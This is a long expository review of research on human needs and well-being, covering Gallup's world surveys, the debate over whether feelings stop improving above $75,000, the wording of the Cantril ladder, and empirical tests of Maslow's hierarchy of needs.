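Yin and colleagues draw on the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven's theory of happiness, in which feelings reflect whether people have met their universal needs and life evaluation reflects how far they have obtained what their culture teaches them to want. They conclude that the index more likely reflects wants, because it predicts the ladder better than it predicts feelings. The suggestion is useful, but the argument is weak because they decide what counts as a want by which outcome it predicts. Living past the age of five is surely a need, and life expectancy is a third of the index. Hunger is also associated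 with people's feelings. In the 123-country study, basic needs accounted for about a quarter of the explained variance in negative feelings.

Diego-Rosell, Bird and Tortora (2018), in *International Determinants of Subjective Well-Being*, used the same averaging over orders as Tay and Diener to study 370,635 people in 153 countries between 2011 and 2013. They measured material well-being by combining six questions about money for food, money for shelter, satisfaction with household income, and having a mobile phone, a television and internet access. The World Database of Happiness lists the importance of this measure for feelings as 0.10, alongside health, social support, work and other factors, so material conditions are related to how people feel.

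The study cannot separate material needs from aspirations because its material measure combines them. It also cannot fairly test whether respect causes good feelings, because its score for feelings counts being treated with respect as a positive feeling, as World Database of Happiness records show.

Ng and Diener treated respect as a need. In their survey of 838,151 people in 158 countries, respect predicted positive feelings better than autonomy or social support did (Dawn, 2014). This agrees with the 123-country study, but the two results are not fully independent, because both studies used Gallup's question about whether people were treated with respect the previous day.

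### Do feelings stop improving at $75,000?

The best-known dispute about money and feelings concerns Americans. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey. Life evaluation kept rising with the logarithm of income, while feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

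Matthew Killingsworth (2021) found no such limit in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 Per Year*. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, collecting about 1.7 million reports. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, while Killingsworth's participants rated their feelings on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their feelings improved with log income at about the same rate above $80,000 as below it.

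The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, reanalysed the phone data, separating happier from unhappier people at each level of income. Among roughly the least happy fifth, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among people in the middle they improved steadily, and among the happiest they improved faster at high incomes. The levelling off doesn't show in the overall average because the faster improvement among the happiest people offsets it.

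They also explained why the 2010 analysis found a limit for everybody. Most Americans answer yes when asked whether they felt happy or enjoyed themselves yesterday, and someone who already answers yes cannot report feeling even better after a pay rise. Researchers could therefore use the questions to identify miserable people, but not to distinguish contented people from delighted ones. The $60,000 to $75,000 limit that the worldwide analysis found for feelings is open to the same objection because it is also based on Gallup's yes-or-no questions.

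Better measurement indicates that higher incomes probably still go with better feelings above $75,000, at least for most Americans. But income only weakly predicts how people feel. In the phone data, typical happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

### Proposed explanations

The simplest explanation is that people answer the ladder question by comparing their lives with a standard, but can report feelings, such as whether they laughed yesterday, without one. Money is an easy standard to use. Diener, Ng and colleagues point out that most people want money and spend much of their waking lives pursuing it, so they treat financial success as a sign of how well life is going.

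Diener added an evolutionary explanation for the link between psychosocial needs and daily feelings. He told Live Science that positive feelings seem to come from "momentary things that are prewired", because people needed each other's support and their own skills to survive. This would explain why respect and company go with enjoyment in every region, but not why food, which people needed at least as much, is a weaker predictor of enjoyment.

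In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), the economist Tibor Scitovsky offered an answer by distinguishing comfort from pleasure. Comfort is the absence of discomfort, as when a person is warm, fed and rested. Pleasure comes from change, either when a discomfort goes away or when something new and stimulating happens. A meal gives a hungry person much more pleasure than it gives someone who has eaten well all day. People who are always comfortable therefore lose some pleasures and have to get others from conversation, learning or using a skill, which are hard to buy. On this view, people count their comforts when they judge their lives but barely notice them on an ordinary day.

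Scitovsky's distinction fits the main pattern well, but it fits negative feelings less well. If money mainly removes discomfort, people in rich countries should have noticeably fewer bad feelings than people in poor countries, but the difference is very small. A defender could reply that a heated house does nothing for anger or sadness. Comfort alone also doesn't explain Killingsworth's finding that the happiest people's feelings improve fastest at high incomes.

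Andrew Oswald, an economist who took no part in the 2010 study, thought that security mattered more than possessions. Savings help people cope financially if they lose a job or fall ill, and people can value that protection even in a year when nothing goes wrong. Kahneman and Deaton found some support for this: divorce, illness and loneliness were associated with more emotional pain among Americans with low incomes than among those with higher incomes. Most lists of needs would include security. If Oswald is right, some of what looks like aspiration is a need for security that Gallup's questions about theft and walking alone do not measure.

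Aspirations also help explain why higher incomes sometimes don't make people feel better off. The American Psychological Association's *Rising Incomes That Coincide With Higher Optimism Key to Well-Being* (2012), a statement on later work by Diener, Tay and Oishi, reports the researchers' warning that rising income might not help people who expected to earn even more. By the same reasoning, people who want little should be able to rate their lives highly without much money, as some studies of Maasai and Amish communities suggest.

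All these explanations assume that the split is in people's lives, but some of it could come from the questionnaire. Gallup asks about both respect and enjoyment "yesterday", but about food over the past twelve months.

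## Could the pattern come from how the questions were asked?

Part of the pattern could come from how the questions were asked. The 123-country study measured all four psychosocial needs partly with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, the same kind of question it used for feelings. A good or bad day can therefore affect people's answers about both respect and enjoyment, but it should hardly change what they say about their food last winter. The ladder question has a separate problem, because its wording makes some people think of wealth and status.

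### Needs that resemble feelings

Some of the questions about needs are close to questions about feelings. Love and pride are both emotions, so someone who says they felt love yesterday is reporting a good feeling as well as a sign of social support. Respect and learning count towards Gallup's index of positive experience, which *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (Vuorre and Przybylski, 2023) used as its measure of good experiences.

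Tay and Diener kept only enjoyment and laughter as positive feelings, so no question measures both needs and well-being in their analysis. This does not solve the problem of the shared time frame, which Diener, Ng and colleagues had acknowledged in 2010.

Tay and Diener's results are some evidence that the questions' time frames don't fully explain the pattern. Basic needs helped to predict negative feelings even though the questions about needs cover a year and those about feelings cover a day, so answers can be related without sharing a time frame. And if the time frame were all that mattered, mastery and autonomy should predict enjoyment as well as respect does, because they also include a question about yesterday, but respect was the strongest predictor. The content of the questions could still explain why respect and social support predicted enjoyment best, because pride and love are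 closer to enjoyment than learning is.

### How one good day can create a correlation

Suppose 100 people receive equal respect from others over the year. Yesterday, 50 had a good day and 50 had a bad one, for reasons unrelated to respect, such as the weather. Of those who had a good day, 90 per cent say they were treated with respect and 80 per cent say they enjoyed themselves. Of those who had a bad day, 60 per cent say they were treated with respect and 40 per cent say they enjoyed themselves. Among people who had the same kind of day, the two answers are unrelated.

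| | Enjoyed yesterday | Did not enjoy it | Share who enjoyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good day, respected | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Good day, not respected | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Bad day, respected | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Bad day, not respected | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Everyone, respected | 48 | 27 | 64% |
| Everyone, not respected | 12 | 13 | 48% |

The correlation of 0.14 between the last two rows comes entirely from mood, but a researcher who sees only those rows would conclude that respected people enjoy life more.

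The real correlation between respect and positive feelings was 0.36, which is harder for mood alone to produce. The correlation that mood creates is the product of its correlations with the two answers (0.35 × 0.41 in the example above). To reach 0.36, mood would have to correlate at 0.45 with reported respect even if it correlated at 0.8 with reported enjoyment. If 75 per cent of all people reported being respected and half of all people had a good day, about 95 per cent would have to report respect after a good day and 55 per cent after a bad one. Mood may well affect people's answers, but a swing that large seems unlikely, so mood probably explains only some of the correlation.

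A less sceptical explanation is that disrespect itself made the day bad, for example if a manager humiliated someone in front of colleagues. The link between respect and enjoyment would then be real, but it would concern how others treated the person that day, which may differ from how they usually do.

The difference in time frames probably weakens the link between food and feelings. A family that ran out of money ten months ago may be eating well now and have had little reason to feel bad yesterday. If Gallup asked whether people had gone hungry yesterday, the answers might predict enjoyment much better than the current ones seem to.

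A habit of saying yes could also contribute to the split. Gallup asks people whether they felt respected, whether they enjoyed themselves, and whether there were times when they lacked money for food. Respondents who agree with whatever the interviewer asks will therefore look respected, cheerful and short of food. This strengthens the link between respect and enjoyment and weakens the link between having enough food and enjoyment. But the same respondents would also say yes to worry, sadness and anger. That should hide any link between respect and having few bad feelings, yet Tay and Diener found one.

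### Short scales and all-or-nothing scores

Shared mood makes correlations too large, while random error makes them too small. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random error. Tay and Diener's short scales had reliabilities of only 0.58 and 0.65, where 1 would mean no error at all. The effect on a correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

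If respect were measured without error, the observed correlation of 0.36 would imply a true correlation of 0.47 with a reliability of 0.58 for feelings, or 0.45 with a reliability of 0.65. Such corrections are common, but this one would be risky because it would also enlarge whatever part of the 0.36 comes from mood.

Error in the feelings scale cannot explain why respect predicts enjoyment better than food does, because it lowers the correlations with all six needs in the same proportion. The scoring of the needs is a more likely source of distortion. For example, the degree to which people meet a need might follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.50 with well-being. If researchers score the top half as "met" and the bottom half as "unmet", the correlation drops to 0.40. If they score only the lowest 10 per cent as unmet, it drops to 0.29. Scoring needs as met or unmet therefore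 makes a need that nearly everybody meets look less important than one that half of people meet, even if both matter equally.

Because a person must answer every question favourably to count as having a need met, an unfavourable answer about yesterday also overrides favourable answers to the other questions. A woman who spent yesterday alone on a long shift may say that she did not feel love. She then counts as lacking social support, even if a dozen relatives would help her in an emergency. Separate correlations for the two questions would help test this objection. It would be much weaker if having someone to count on predicted enjoyment almost as well as feeling love did.

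### Does the ladder make people think of money?

*The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) tested five versions of the question on 1,581 UK adults. Each person rated their life using one version, then described in a few words what the top and bottom of the scale meant to them. The researchers counted how many of the words about the top came from standard word lists for power and money.

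| Version of the question | Words about power or money |
|---|---|
| Original ladder | 17.3% |
| Ladder removed | about 11% |
| Ladder and "bottom" and "top" removed | about 7% |
| "Most harmonious life" instead of "best possible life", also without ladder, "bottom" or "top" | about 5% |

(The fifth version asked about the happiest possible life and also drew fewer such words than the ladder.)

People still mentioned money when the question had no ladder, but they wrote more about security and comfort and less about being rich. The ladder image may therefore make aspirations seem more important to people, and security less important, than another question would.

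The ladder also lowered the level people wanted, to 8.4 on average compared with 8.9 without it, and less than a third wanted the top step. This is odd because the question defines the top step as the best possible life for the person answering. Some people may picture a millionaire's life at the top and not want it. But most people did not choose 10 in the other versions either, and Nilsson and colleagues could not explain why.

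The experiment is good evidence that wording affects what people think the scale means, but weaker evidence about how they score themselves. Most of the words in the descriptions had nothing to do with power or money. A computer model given one description from the original version and one from the version without the ladder could tell which was which only 62 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). The researchers tested the first two versions in February and the other three in March, and assigned people at random only within each month, so the comparison between the first two is the cleanest.

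People's ratings of their own social status predicted their score on the original ladder with a coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.43 when the ladder was removed. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so the difference is about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance. The coefficient for the happiness version was 0.31, which differs much more clearly from the original ladder's. Nobody in the experiment answered questions about hunger or shelter, so the results cannot show how much the wording adds to the link between basic needs and life evaluation.

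### The same people, asked about satisfaction

If the ladder's wording produced the material half of the pattern, a differently worded question about life as a whole should give a different result. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries, asks both the ladder question and "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" It also asks about money, health and relationships, and all of these questions are answered on a scale from 0 to 10. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) calculated the correlations between the answers within each country and averaged them.

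| | Ladder | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and material stability | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Close relationships | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| How happy the person usually feels | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The ladder has a weaker link with relationships than the satisfaction question does, but no stronger link with money. This fits the UK experiment, where people wrote more about relationships when the ladder was removed.

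In the Global Flourishing Study, relationships correlate with ladder scores at least as strongly as money does, whereas in Tay and Diener's study, the basic needs of food and shelter accounted for 63 per cent of what all the needs together explained. That share may depend partly on how they measured needs and whom they compared. The Global Flourishing Study asks people how content they are with their relationships, which is already a judgement about part of their lives, and how often they worry about bills, food, safety or housing, which is not the same as going without. It also includes no low-income countries, and correlations within countries leave out the large differences between rich and poor ones.

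Two features of the questionnaire complicate the comparison. Interviewers repeatedly told people to think of the ladder again when they answered the other questions, including the one about satisfaction. Padgett and colleagues point out that the ladder image therefore cannot explain the differences they found, and that answers to the two questions might differ more in a survey without those reminders. The order of the questions could have the opposite effect. The ladder question opens the yearly questionnaire, while the satisfaction question comes right after the one about happiness. People may give similar answers to neighbouring questions, which would inflate the 0.71.

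The wording seems to matter far more when researchers compare countries. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and found that GDP per person correlated at 0.58 with countries' average ladder scores but at only 0.05 with their average life satisfaction. Sweden came second on the ladder but in the middle on satisfaction, while Indonesia came first on satisfaction and fifth on the ladder. The estimates are rough because they cover only 22 countries (the 95 per cent ranges run from 0.21 to 0.80 for the ladder and from −0.38 to 0.46 for satisfaction), but they give a reason to doubt that national income predicts every kind of life evaluation as well as it predicts the ladder.

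### Is one question about life enough?

Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), who edit the World Happiness Report, defend the ladder in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*. They argue that researchers should measure well-being with one overall question about life and use everything else to explain the answers. They are replying to Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, who prefer an index that adds up happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and finances. Helliwell and colleagues object that most of these are causes of well-being, and that an index reflects its creators' opinion of what matters. They also argue that policymakers need a single outcome to compare policies.

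They deny that income has too much influence on the ladder, reporting that it has a similar effect on life satisfaction in Gallup's data. That evidence comes from a 2010 analysis of the poll's early years, the only ones in which Gallup asked both questions widely. It covers many more countries than the Global Flourishing Study but is much older, and the conflict between the two remains unresolved. John Helliwell co-wrote both the defence and the study by Lomas and colleagues.

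Their argument about Indonesia is less convincing. They say it ranks well above Sweden in VanderWeele and Johnson's index because of the weights the researchers chose, not because of how Indonesians and Swedes evaluate their own lives. But Indonesians also reported higher satisfaction than Swedes on a single question, which involved no weights.

For research on needs, Helliwell and colleagues are right to keep the causes of well-being out of the measure of well-being. But asking people only to rate their lives would hide much of what psychosocial needs seem to do, because these needs are most strongly linked to daily feelings. Food and shelter would then look like the most important needs partly because of the question researchers chose.

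If a new survey has room for only one such question, Lomas and colleagues recommend life satisfaction. They recommend the ladder as the second question. They would keep the ladder in surveys that already use it, because changing the question would prevent comparison with earlier years.

### Which results are most exposed?

The objections apply most strongly to the size of the link between psychosocial needs and positive feelings. The correlation of 0.36 for respect probably overstates the effect of lasting respect on people's feelings. The ranking of respect above social support could also change with different questions.

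The link between basic needs and the ladder is less likely to come from how the questions were asked. The basic needs questions took yes-or-no answers about the past year, while the ladder used a score from 0 to 10, so yesterday's mood is less likely to affect both. Financial worries were also about as strongly associated with the ladder as with life satisfaction, which suggests that the ladder's wording did not create the link. The 63 per cent share is less certain than the link itself.

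Most of these objections also don't undermine the finding that income is only weakly related to feelings, since a bad mood hardly changes what people earn. Killingsworth's phone survey found a weak relation too, without relying on yes-or-no questions about yesterday. The strong relation between national income and life evaluation is less certain, because it may depend on asking people to rate their lives on a ladder.

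### A survey that could separate the explanations

Researchers could randomly assign each respondent to answer questions about every need over either the previous day or the past year. If the time frame creates the split, hunger yesterday should predict yesterday's enjoyment much better than hunger over the past year does, and respect yesterday should also predict it better than respect over the past year.

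They could also ask about needs and feelings on different days. A sunny Tuesday cannot brighten both an answer about respect on Wednesday and an answer about enjoyment six weeks later. For some respondents, they could ask a companion how others had treated the person that day. The three explanations for the link between respect and enjoyment lead to different results:

| Source of the link | Respect and feelings measured weeks apart | Companion's report of respect, same day |
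|---|---|---|
| Mood affects both answers | Link disappears | Little or no link |
| Treatment that day affects feelings | Link mostly disappears | Link remains |
| Lasting respect affects feelings | Link remains | Link remains |

Permanently cheerful people would give favourable answers on any day, so researchers would have to interview the same people several times and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. The Global Flourishing Study plans to do this every year until 2027. Interviews a year apart can rule out the effect of one day's mood, but they are too infrequent to show whether being treated well on a given day makes that day better.

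## Do needs have to be met in Maslow's order?

Needs probably don't have to be met in Maslow's order. In the 123-country study, the benefit of having one need met hardly depended on which other needs a person had met. People with few needs met are more likely to have food and shelter than respect, as Maslow would expect, but the order reverses among people with most needs met, and for the average person in the most deprived countries. The study can't rule out that hunger still dominates what people want, because it measured what people had and how they felt, not what they were trying to get.

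### Three separate claims

People often treat Maslow's hierarchy as one claim, but they may mean any of these:

- People usually meet lower needs, such as food and safety, before higher ones, such as esteem.
- An unmet lower need dominates a person's motivation (prepotency).
- Higher needs bring no benefit until a person has met the lower ones.

The order in which needs dominate people's attention can differ from the order in which meeting them improves well-being, and from the order in which countries meet them. A refugee may think about little except food, which fits Maslow's idea of prepotency, and still feel much better after a friend visits, even before getting enough to eat. A country may feed its people before it educates them simply because meals cost less than universities, whatever its people want most.

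Maslow was writing about motivation, but the claim about benefits matters more for policy, because it would justify an aid programme in leaving friendship and respect until later. *The hierarchy of needs* (Rojas, Méndez and Watkins-Fassler, 2023) says that Maslow's theory has strongly influenced how development planners set priorities.

### Early tests

In *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), Wahba and Bridwell reviewed two kinds of study and found little support for the hierarchy in either. Factor-analytic studies look for questions that the same people tend to score high on. Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023), a psychologist's blog post, explains that these studies were a poor test of the hierarchy because they can help to show whether love and esteem are separate needs, but not which comes first. The other studies asked people to rank the needs by importance, and none produced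 Maslow's order.

Later rankings came closer to Maslow's order. In an online sample of 943 people, four of the needs fell into his order on average, but relationships came first, ahead of food and safety. Among 129 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga in 2023, the average ranking matched Maslow's order completely. Individual students differed a good deal, and some ranked self-actualization above physiological needs.

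Replication Index calls the students' rankings the strongest evidence so far that needs differ in importance as Maslow thought. But the rankings are poor evidence for prepotency. If a satisfied need stops motivating people, well-fed students should not be preoccupied with food. Those who rank it first are probably imagining life without it, so their answers show what they think they could least do without.

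In *Testing Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, Hagerty (1999) instead followed 88 countries from 1960 to 1994, using yearly measures of all five needs. Countries tended to achieve the needs in Maslow's sequence, and their progress partly followed the S-shaped curve that Hagerty derived from the theory. He also expected countries to slow their growth in one area in order to speed it up in another, but they did not.

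This is good evidence that countries develop in roughly Maslow's order, but weaker evidence that individuals meet their needs in that order. National averages could follow it even if no citizen did, for example if the poor got more food and then the rich got more universities. The prediction that failed is also the one closest to prepotency. If the most urgent need took up most of a country's effort, progress on the others should have come later.

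### How the item response model works

Tay and Diener studied the order in which needs are met using an item response model, which researchers often use to analyse exams. If nearly everyone who solves problem B also solves problem A, but not the other way round, A is probably easier. Tay and Diener treated each of the six needs as an exam problem and a met need as a correct answer.

The model predicts the log-odds of meeting each need. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. The equation is

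log-odds of meeting a need = intercept + (personal slope × person's overall fulfilment) + (country slope × country's overall fulfilment)

Overall fulfilment is a summary of how well a person or country does across all six needs. On both scales, 0 is the average, and one unit is usually a standard deviation in models of this kind. The intercept shows how easily an average person in an average country meets the need. The slopes show how much the log-odds of meeting it change with each extra unit of personal or national fulfilment.

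| Need | Intercept | Personal slope | Country slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Respect | 0.73 | 2.08 | −0.19 |

For someone one unit below average in an average country, the log-odds of respect are 0.73 − 2.08 = −1.35, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.35), or about 0.21. The log-odds of having basic needs met are 1.01 − 0.46 = 0.55, which gives a probability of 0.63. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

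| Person's overall fulfilment | Country's overall fulfilment | Chance of having basic needs met | Chance of having respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 63% | 21% |
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 67% |
| +1 | 0 | 81% | 94% |
| 0 | −2 | 47% | 75% |
| 0 | +2 | 90% | 59% |

In an average country, food and shelter are much more common than respect among people with low overall fulfilment. Respect becomes equally common when overall fulfilment is slightly above average, at about 0.17 units, and more common beyond that point.

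The order reverses because personal fulfilment predicts respect much more strongly than it predicts basic needs. One extra unit of personal fulfilment multiplies the odds of respect by 8 but the odds of having basic needs met by only 1.6. An extra unit of national fulfilment multiplies the odds of having basic needs met by almost 1.8, so having enough food and shelter depends at least as much on the country as on how well the person is doing otherwise. This makes sense if food depends on harvests, prices and wages, while respect depends mostly on family and neighbours.

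The result for very deprived countries is the hardest to reconcile with Maslow's order, which should be clearest where many people go hungry. If the answers about the two needs are otherwise unrelated, as such models usually assume, about 40 per cent of average people in a country at −2 have respect but lack food or shelter, and only about 12 per cent have food and shelter but lack respect. If everyone had to secure food and shelter before respect, nobody would be in the first group.

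### What the model cannot show about order

The reversal among people with high overall fulfilment is partly built into the method. The model estimates overall fulfilment from the same six needs, and respect counts heavily towards the estimate because its slope is so steep. People with high scores are therefore likely, almost by definition, to have their need for respect met.

The order also depends on how strict the questions are. A single shortage in twelve months is enough for a person's basic needs to count as unmet, but one good day and something to be proud of are enough for their need for respect to count as met. If Gallup had asked whether people ate yesterday and whether everyone had respected them all year, food would probably have come first nearly everywhere. A fair comparison would need equally strict questions, which are hard to write because there is no obvious amount of respect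 that equals three meals a day.

Finally, each person answered only once. Someone with respect but too little food may have eaten well for years and then lost a job last month, in which case their need for food was met first.

### Does each need predict the next one up?

In *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy*, Taormina and Gao (2013) wrote new questionnaires for Maslow's five needs and gave them to 386 adults. The more fully people had satisfied a need, the more fully they had satisfied the one directly above it. The researchers took this as support for Maslow's theory that needs are met in order.

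The result fits Maslow's order, but we would also see it if some people were simply luckier or more contented than others and so scored higher on every need. Scores on all five needs went up with life satisfaction and down with anxiety. A correlation also can't show which need was met first, because if safety helps predict belonging, the reverse is also true.

A stricter test of Maslow's order would look for people with a lot of belonging and very little safety. If safety has to come before belonging, there should be no such people, however strongly the two are correlated. In *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, Ding and Kuvaas (2025) make a similar point about self-determination theory. Its supporters describe autonomy, competence and relatedness as necessary, but often test the theory with ordinary regression, which isn't suited to claims about necessity.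 Ding and Kuvaas instead studied employees in Germany, Britain and the United States using necessary condition analysis, which checks whether high levels of an outcome ever occur without the supposed condition. Researchers could test Maslow's order in the same way.

A much larger sample from Mexico does not show Taormina and Gao's pattern at the bottom of the hierarchy. Méndez and Rojas (2024), in *Change in Maslow's hierarchy of basic needs*, used a 2014 national survey of 38,560 adults and matched fourteen of its measures to the five needs. Physiological needs had their weakest correlation with safety, the next need up (0.13), and their strongest with self-actualization, the furthest away (0.25). Higher up, neighbouring needs were more strongly correlated, at 0.41 between safety and love, 0.51 between love and esteem, and 0.68 between esteem and self-actualization. The last correlation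 may be partly due to similar questions, since one esteem item was about having accomplished something and one self-actualization item about doing worthwhile things.

### Does respect help people who lack food?

Even if people usually meet needs in a certain order, meeting a higher need might still help them before they have met the lower ones. Tay and Diener tested this by looking for interactions. Two needs interact if the benefit of meeting one depends on whether the person has met the other. The invented ladder scores below show the difference between needs that interact and needs that don't.

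| | Neither need met | Food only | Respect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits simply add up | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Respect helps only people who have food | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |

In the top row, respect adds half a step for everyone. In the bottom row, respect adds half a step for people with food and nothing for people without food, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A strict hierarchy would produce positive interactions like this across many pairs of needs.

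When Tay and Diener added interactions between all fifteen pairs of the six needs to their models, the variance explained rose by at most 1 percentage point. The benefit of meeting one need therefore depends little on whether the others are met. For example, respect is associated with better feelings both among people who lack food and among those who have it.

One per cent sounds negligible, but interactions usually explain little variance even when they matter. To judge the result, we need to know how much a true hierarchy would have added. Suppose that 70 per cent of people have their basic needs met, that respect is equally common among people with and without them, and that respect benefits only those who have them. The interaction would then add

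(correlation between respect and well-being)² × (share without basic needs / share with them)

Respect had a correlation of 0.36 with positive feelings, which comes to 0.36² × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 5.6 per cent of the variance. That is far more than Tay and Diener found, so the idea that respect does nothing for hungry people's daily feelings looks wrong.

A milder version of Maslow's claim could still be true. On the same assumptions, if this one pair of needs produced the whole 1 per cent, respect would benefit people without food and shelter about half as much as people with them. The test is also less decisive for life evaluation, because its links with the higher needs are weaker. A need with a correlation of 0.18 would add only about 1.4 per cent even if it benefited nobody who lacked food or shelter.

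Scoring needs as met or unmet could hide a hierarchy as well, because it groups families who ran short of food once with families who are starving. Maslow's main example was extreme hunger. If respect stops mattering only near starvation, the effect would be hard to detect because the few people in that condition would be far outnumbered by those who ran short once. Random errors in the answers make interactions between needs even harder to detect, because an error on either need can put someone in the wrong group.

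Studies of people in insecure conditions support Tay and Diener's findings. Chen, Assche and colleagues (2015), in *Does Psychological Need Satisfaction Matter*, surveyed 224 young adults in South Africa, where public safety is low, and 357 socio-economically deprived adults in China. In both groups, people whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied had higher well-being, even after allowing for safety. This link did not depend on how satisfied people were with their safety, but studies with samples this small could easily have missed a moderate effect of safety on the link.

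*Do psychological needs play a role in times of uncertainty*, a study of the COVID-19 crisis, likewise concluded that these psychological needs are not just a "luxury good". It also found that unsatisfied or frustrated psychological needs partly explained the link between feeling insecure and having poorer mental health. Insecurity may therefore make the higher needs harder to meet without making them less valuable.

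### Which needs matter most in Mexico?

Rojas and colleagues used a large, representative Mexican survey to test four assumptions that people commonly associate with Maslow:

- People satisfy their needs in sequence.
- Income helps people to satisfy the needs that matter.
- A need's place in the hierarchy matches its contribution to well-being.
- The best path starts with physiological needs and ends with self-actualization.

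They rejected all four, and recommended that governments pursue several needs together and pay more attention to love, belonging and esteem.

Méndez and Rojas added the five needs to a model of life satisfaction one at a time, starting with the strongest predictor. Love and belonging came first and explained 28.7 per cent of the variance. Esteem added 6.5 per cent, physiological needs 1.8, safety 1.4 and self-actualization 0.1.

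As in the 123-country study, these figures depend on the order in which the needs were entered. The correlations and coefficients that Méndez and Rojas report are enough to calculate how much each need would have explained if it had been entered first or last.

| Need | Entered first | Entered last | People with a high score on the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and belonging | 28.7% | 6.9% | 76.8% |
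| Esteem | 24.1% | 2.3% | 80.0% |
| Self-actualization | 18.3% | 0.1% | 77.9% |
| Safety | 14.4% | 1.3% | 44.2% |
| Physiological | 7.0% | 1.5% | 18.1% |

Love and belonging are the strongest predictor either way, but their lead over physiological needs shrinks from 21.7 percentage points to 5.4. Physiological needs rise from last place to third because they overlap little with the other needs.

The way the survey measured the needs also favours love. People rated their satisfaction with their family, affective and social life from 0 to 10, the same scale they used for satisfaction with life as a whole. For physiological needs, the survey asked about running short of food, how often people ate foods such as meat and fruit, and how many of eight household goods they owned, including a car and a microwave oven. A tendency to give high ratings would raise both satisfaction scores, but not the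 number of goods a person owned.

For the same reason, the last column is weak evidence against Maslow's sequence. Only 18.1 per cent of people scored high on physiological needs, but someone can eat well every day and still not score high because they lack a car and a computer. The measures of the five needs are too different for their percentages to show which need people meet first.

Maslow also probably would not have expected food to be the best predictor of life satisfaction. As Méndez and Rojas point out, he thought that satisfying lower needs brings calm and that satisfying higher needs brings deeper happiness. Their results therefore count against the popular idea that lower needs matter more for well-being, but hardly against prepotency.

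### Support from the World Values Survey

Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023), in *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the hierarchy using the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs and values. Among 69,000 people in 48 countries, satisfaction with health and finances predicted life satisfaction, as did answers about family, friends, work and leisure. When they compared countries, only financial satisfaction was a significant predictor.

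The study supports the idea that several kinds of need matter, but it provides little evidence that they form a hierarchy, because needs would also predict life satisfaction if people could meet them in any order. Some of the measures also don't show whether needs were met. People said how important family, friends, work and leisure were to them, and a lonely person may value friends highly because they have none.

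### Does hunger dominate what people want?

None of these surveys directly measured what people want, notice and pursue. Two women who went without food last month would give Gallup the same answer, even if one spent every day looking for food and the other gave her last meal to a guest to keep her neighbours' respect.

The near-additive benefits in the 123-country study don't refute prepotency, because a hungry person who wants only food may still feel better when someone treats her kindly. The large share of life evaluation associated with basic needs doesn't support prepotency either, because people can value having enough to eat when they judge their lives, even if they don't think about food for the rest of the day.

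Sheldon and Gunz (2009), in *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements*, found in a survey, an experiment and a study over time that people want more autonomy, competence or relatedness when they feel they lack it. Unmet psychological needs therefore motivate people as well as making them less happy. But these studies do not show what happens when such a need competes with hunger.

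To test Maslow's order, researchers would have to follow the same people as their access to food changed and record what they thought about and how they spent their time and money. If Maslow was right, their interest in company and respect should fade as they get hungrier and return once they eat regularly. The researchers would also need to distinguish what people want from what they are able to do, because a hungry person may stop seeing friends only because they lack the energy.

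### An evolutionary revision of the pyramid

In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) wanted to keep the hierarchy but thought Maslow had conflated different kinds of priority. They illustrate part of the problem with bird migration. Shorter days trigger the journey, but birds evolved to migrate because it helps them survive and reproduce. Explaining what triggers a behaviour is therefore different from explaining its function, and both differ from explaining when it develops during life.

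The distinction exposes some problems with Maslow's order. He classed sexual desire with the physiological needs at the bottom, but it becomes active only in adolescence, long after children start to want affection. Early motives also persist in adulthood. Adults still need food, and they remain very sensitive to rejection even when their friendships are secure. Kenrick and colleagues therefore draw the levels of their pyramid as overlapping triangles, to show that later motives add to earlier ones without replacing them.

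"Renovating the Pyramid of Needs" changes Maslow's order to physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. It puts parenting at the top because people have to survive, form relationships and find a partner before they can raise children. It removes self-actualization because it may not have evolved as a separate motive. Musicians and painters who develop their talents often gain status and romantic partners, so the drive to create may be part of the drives for status and a mate, even if the artist never thinks about either.

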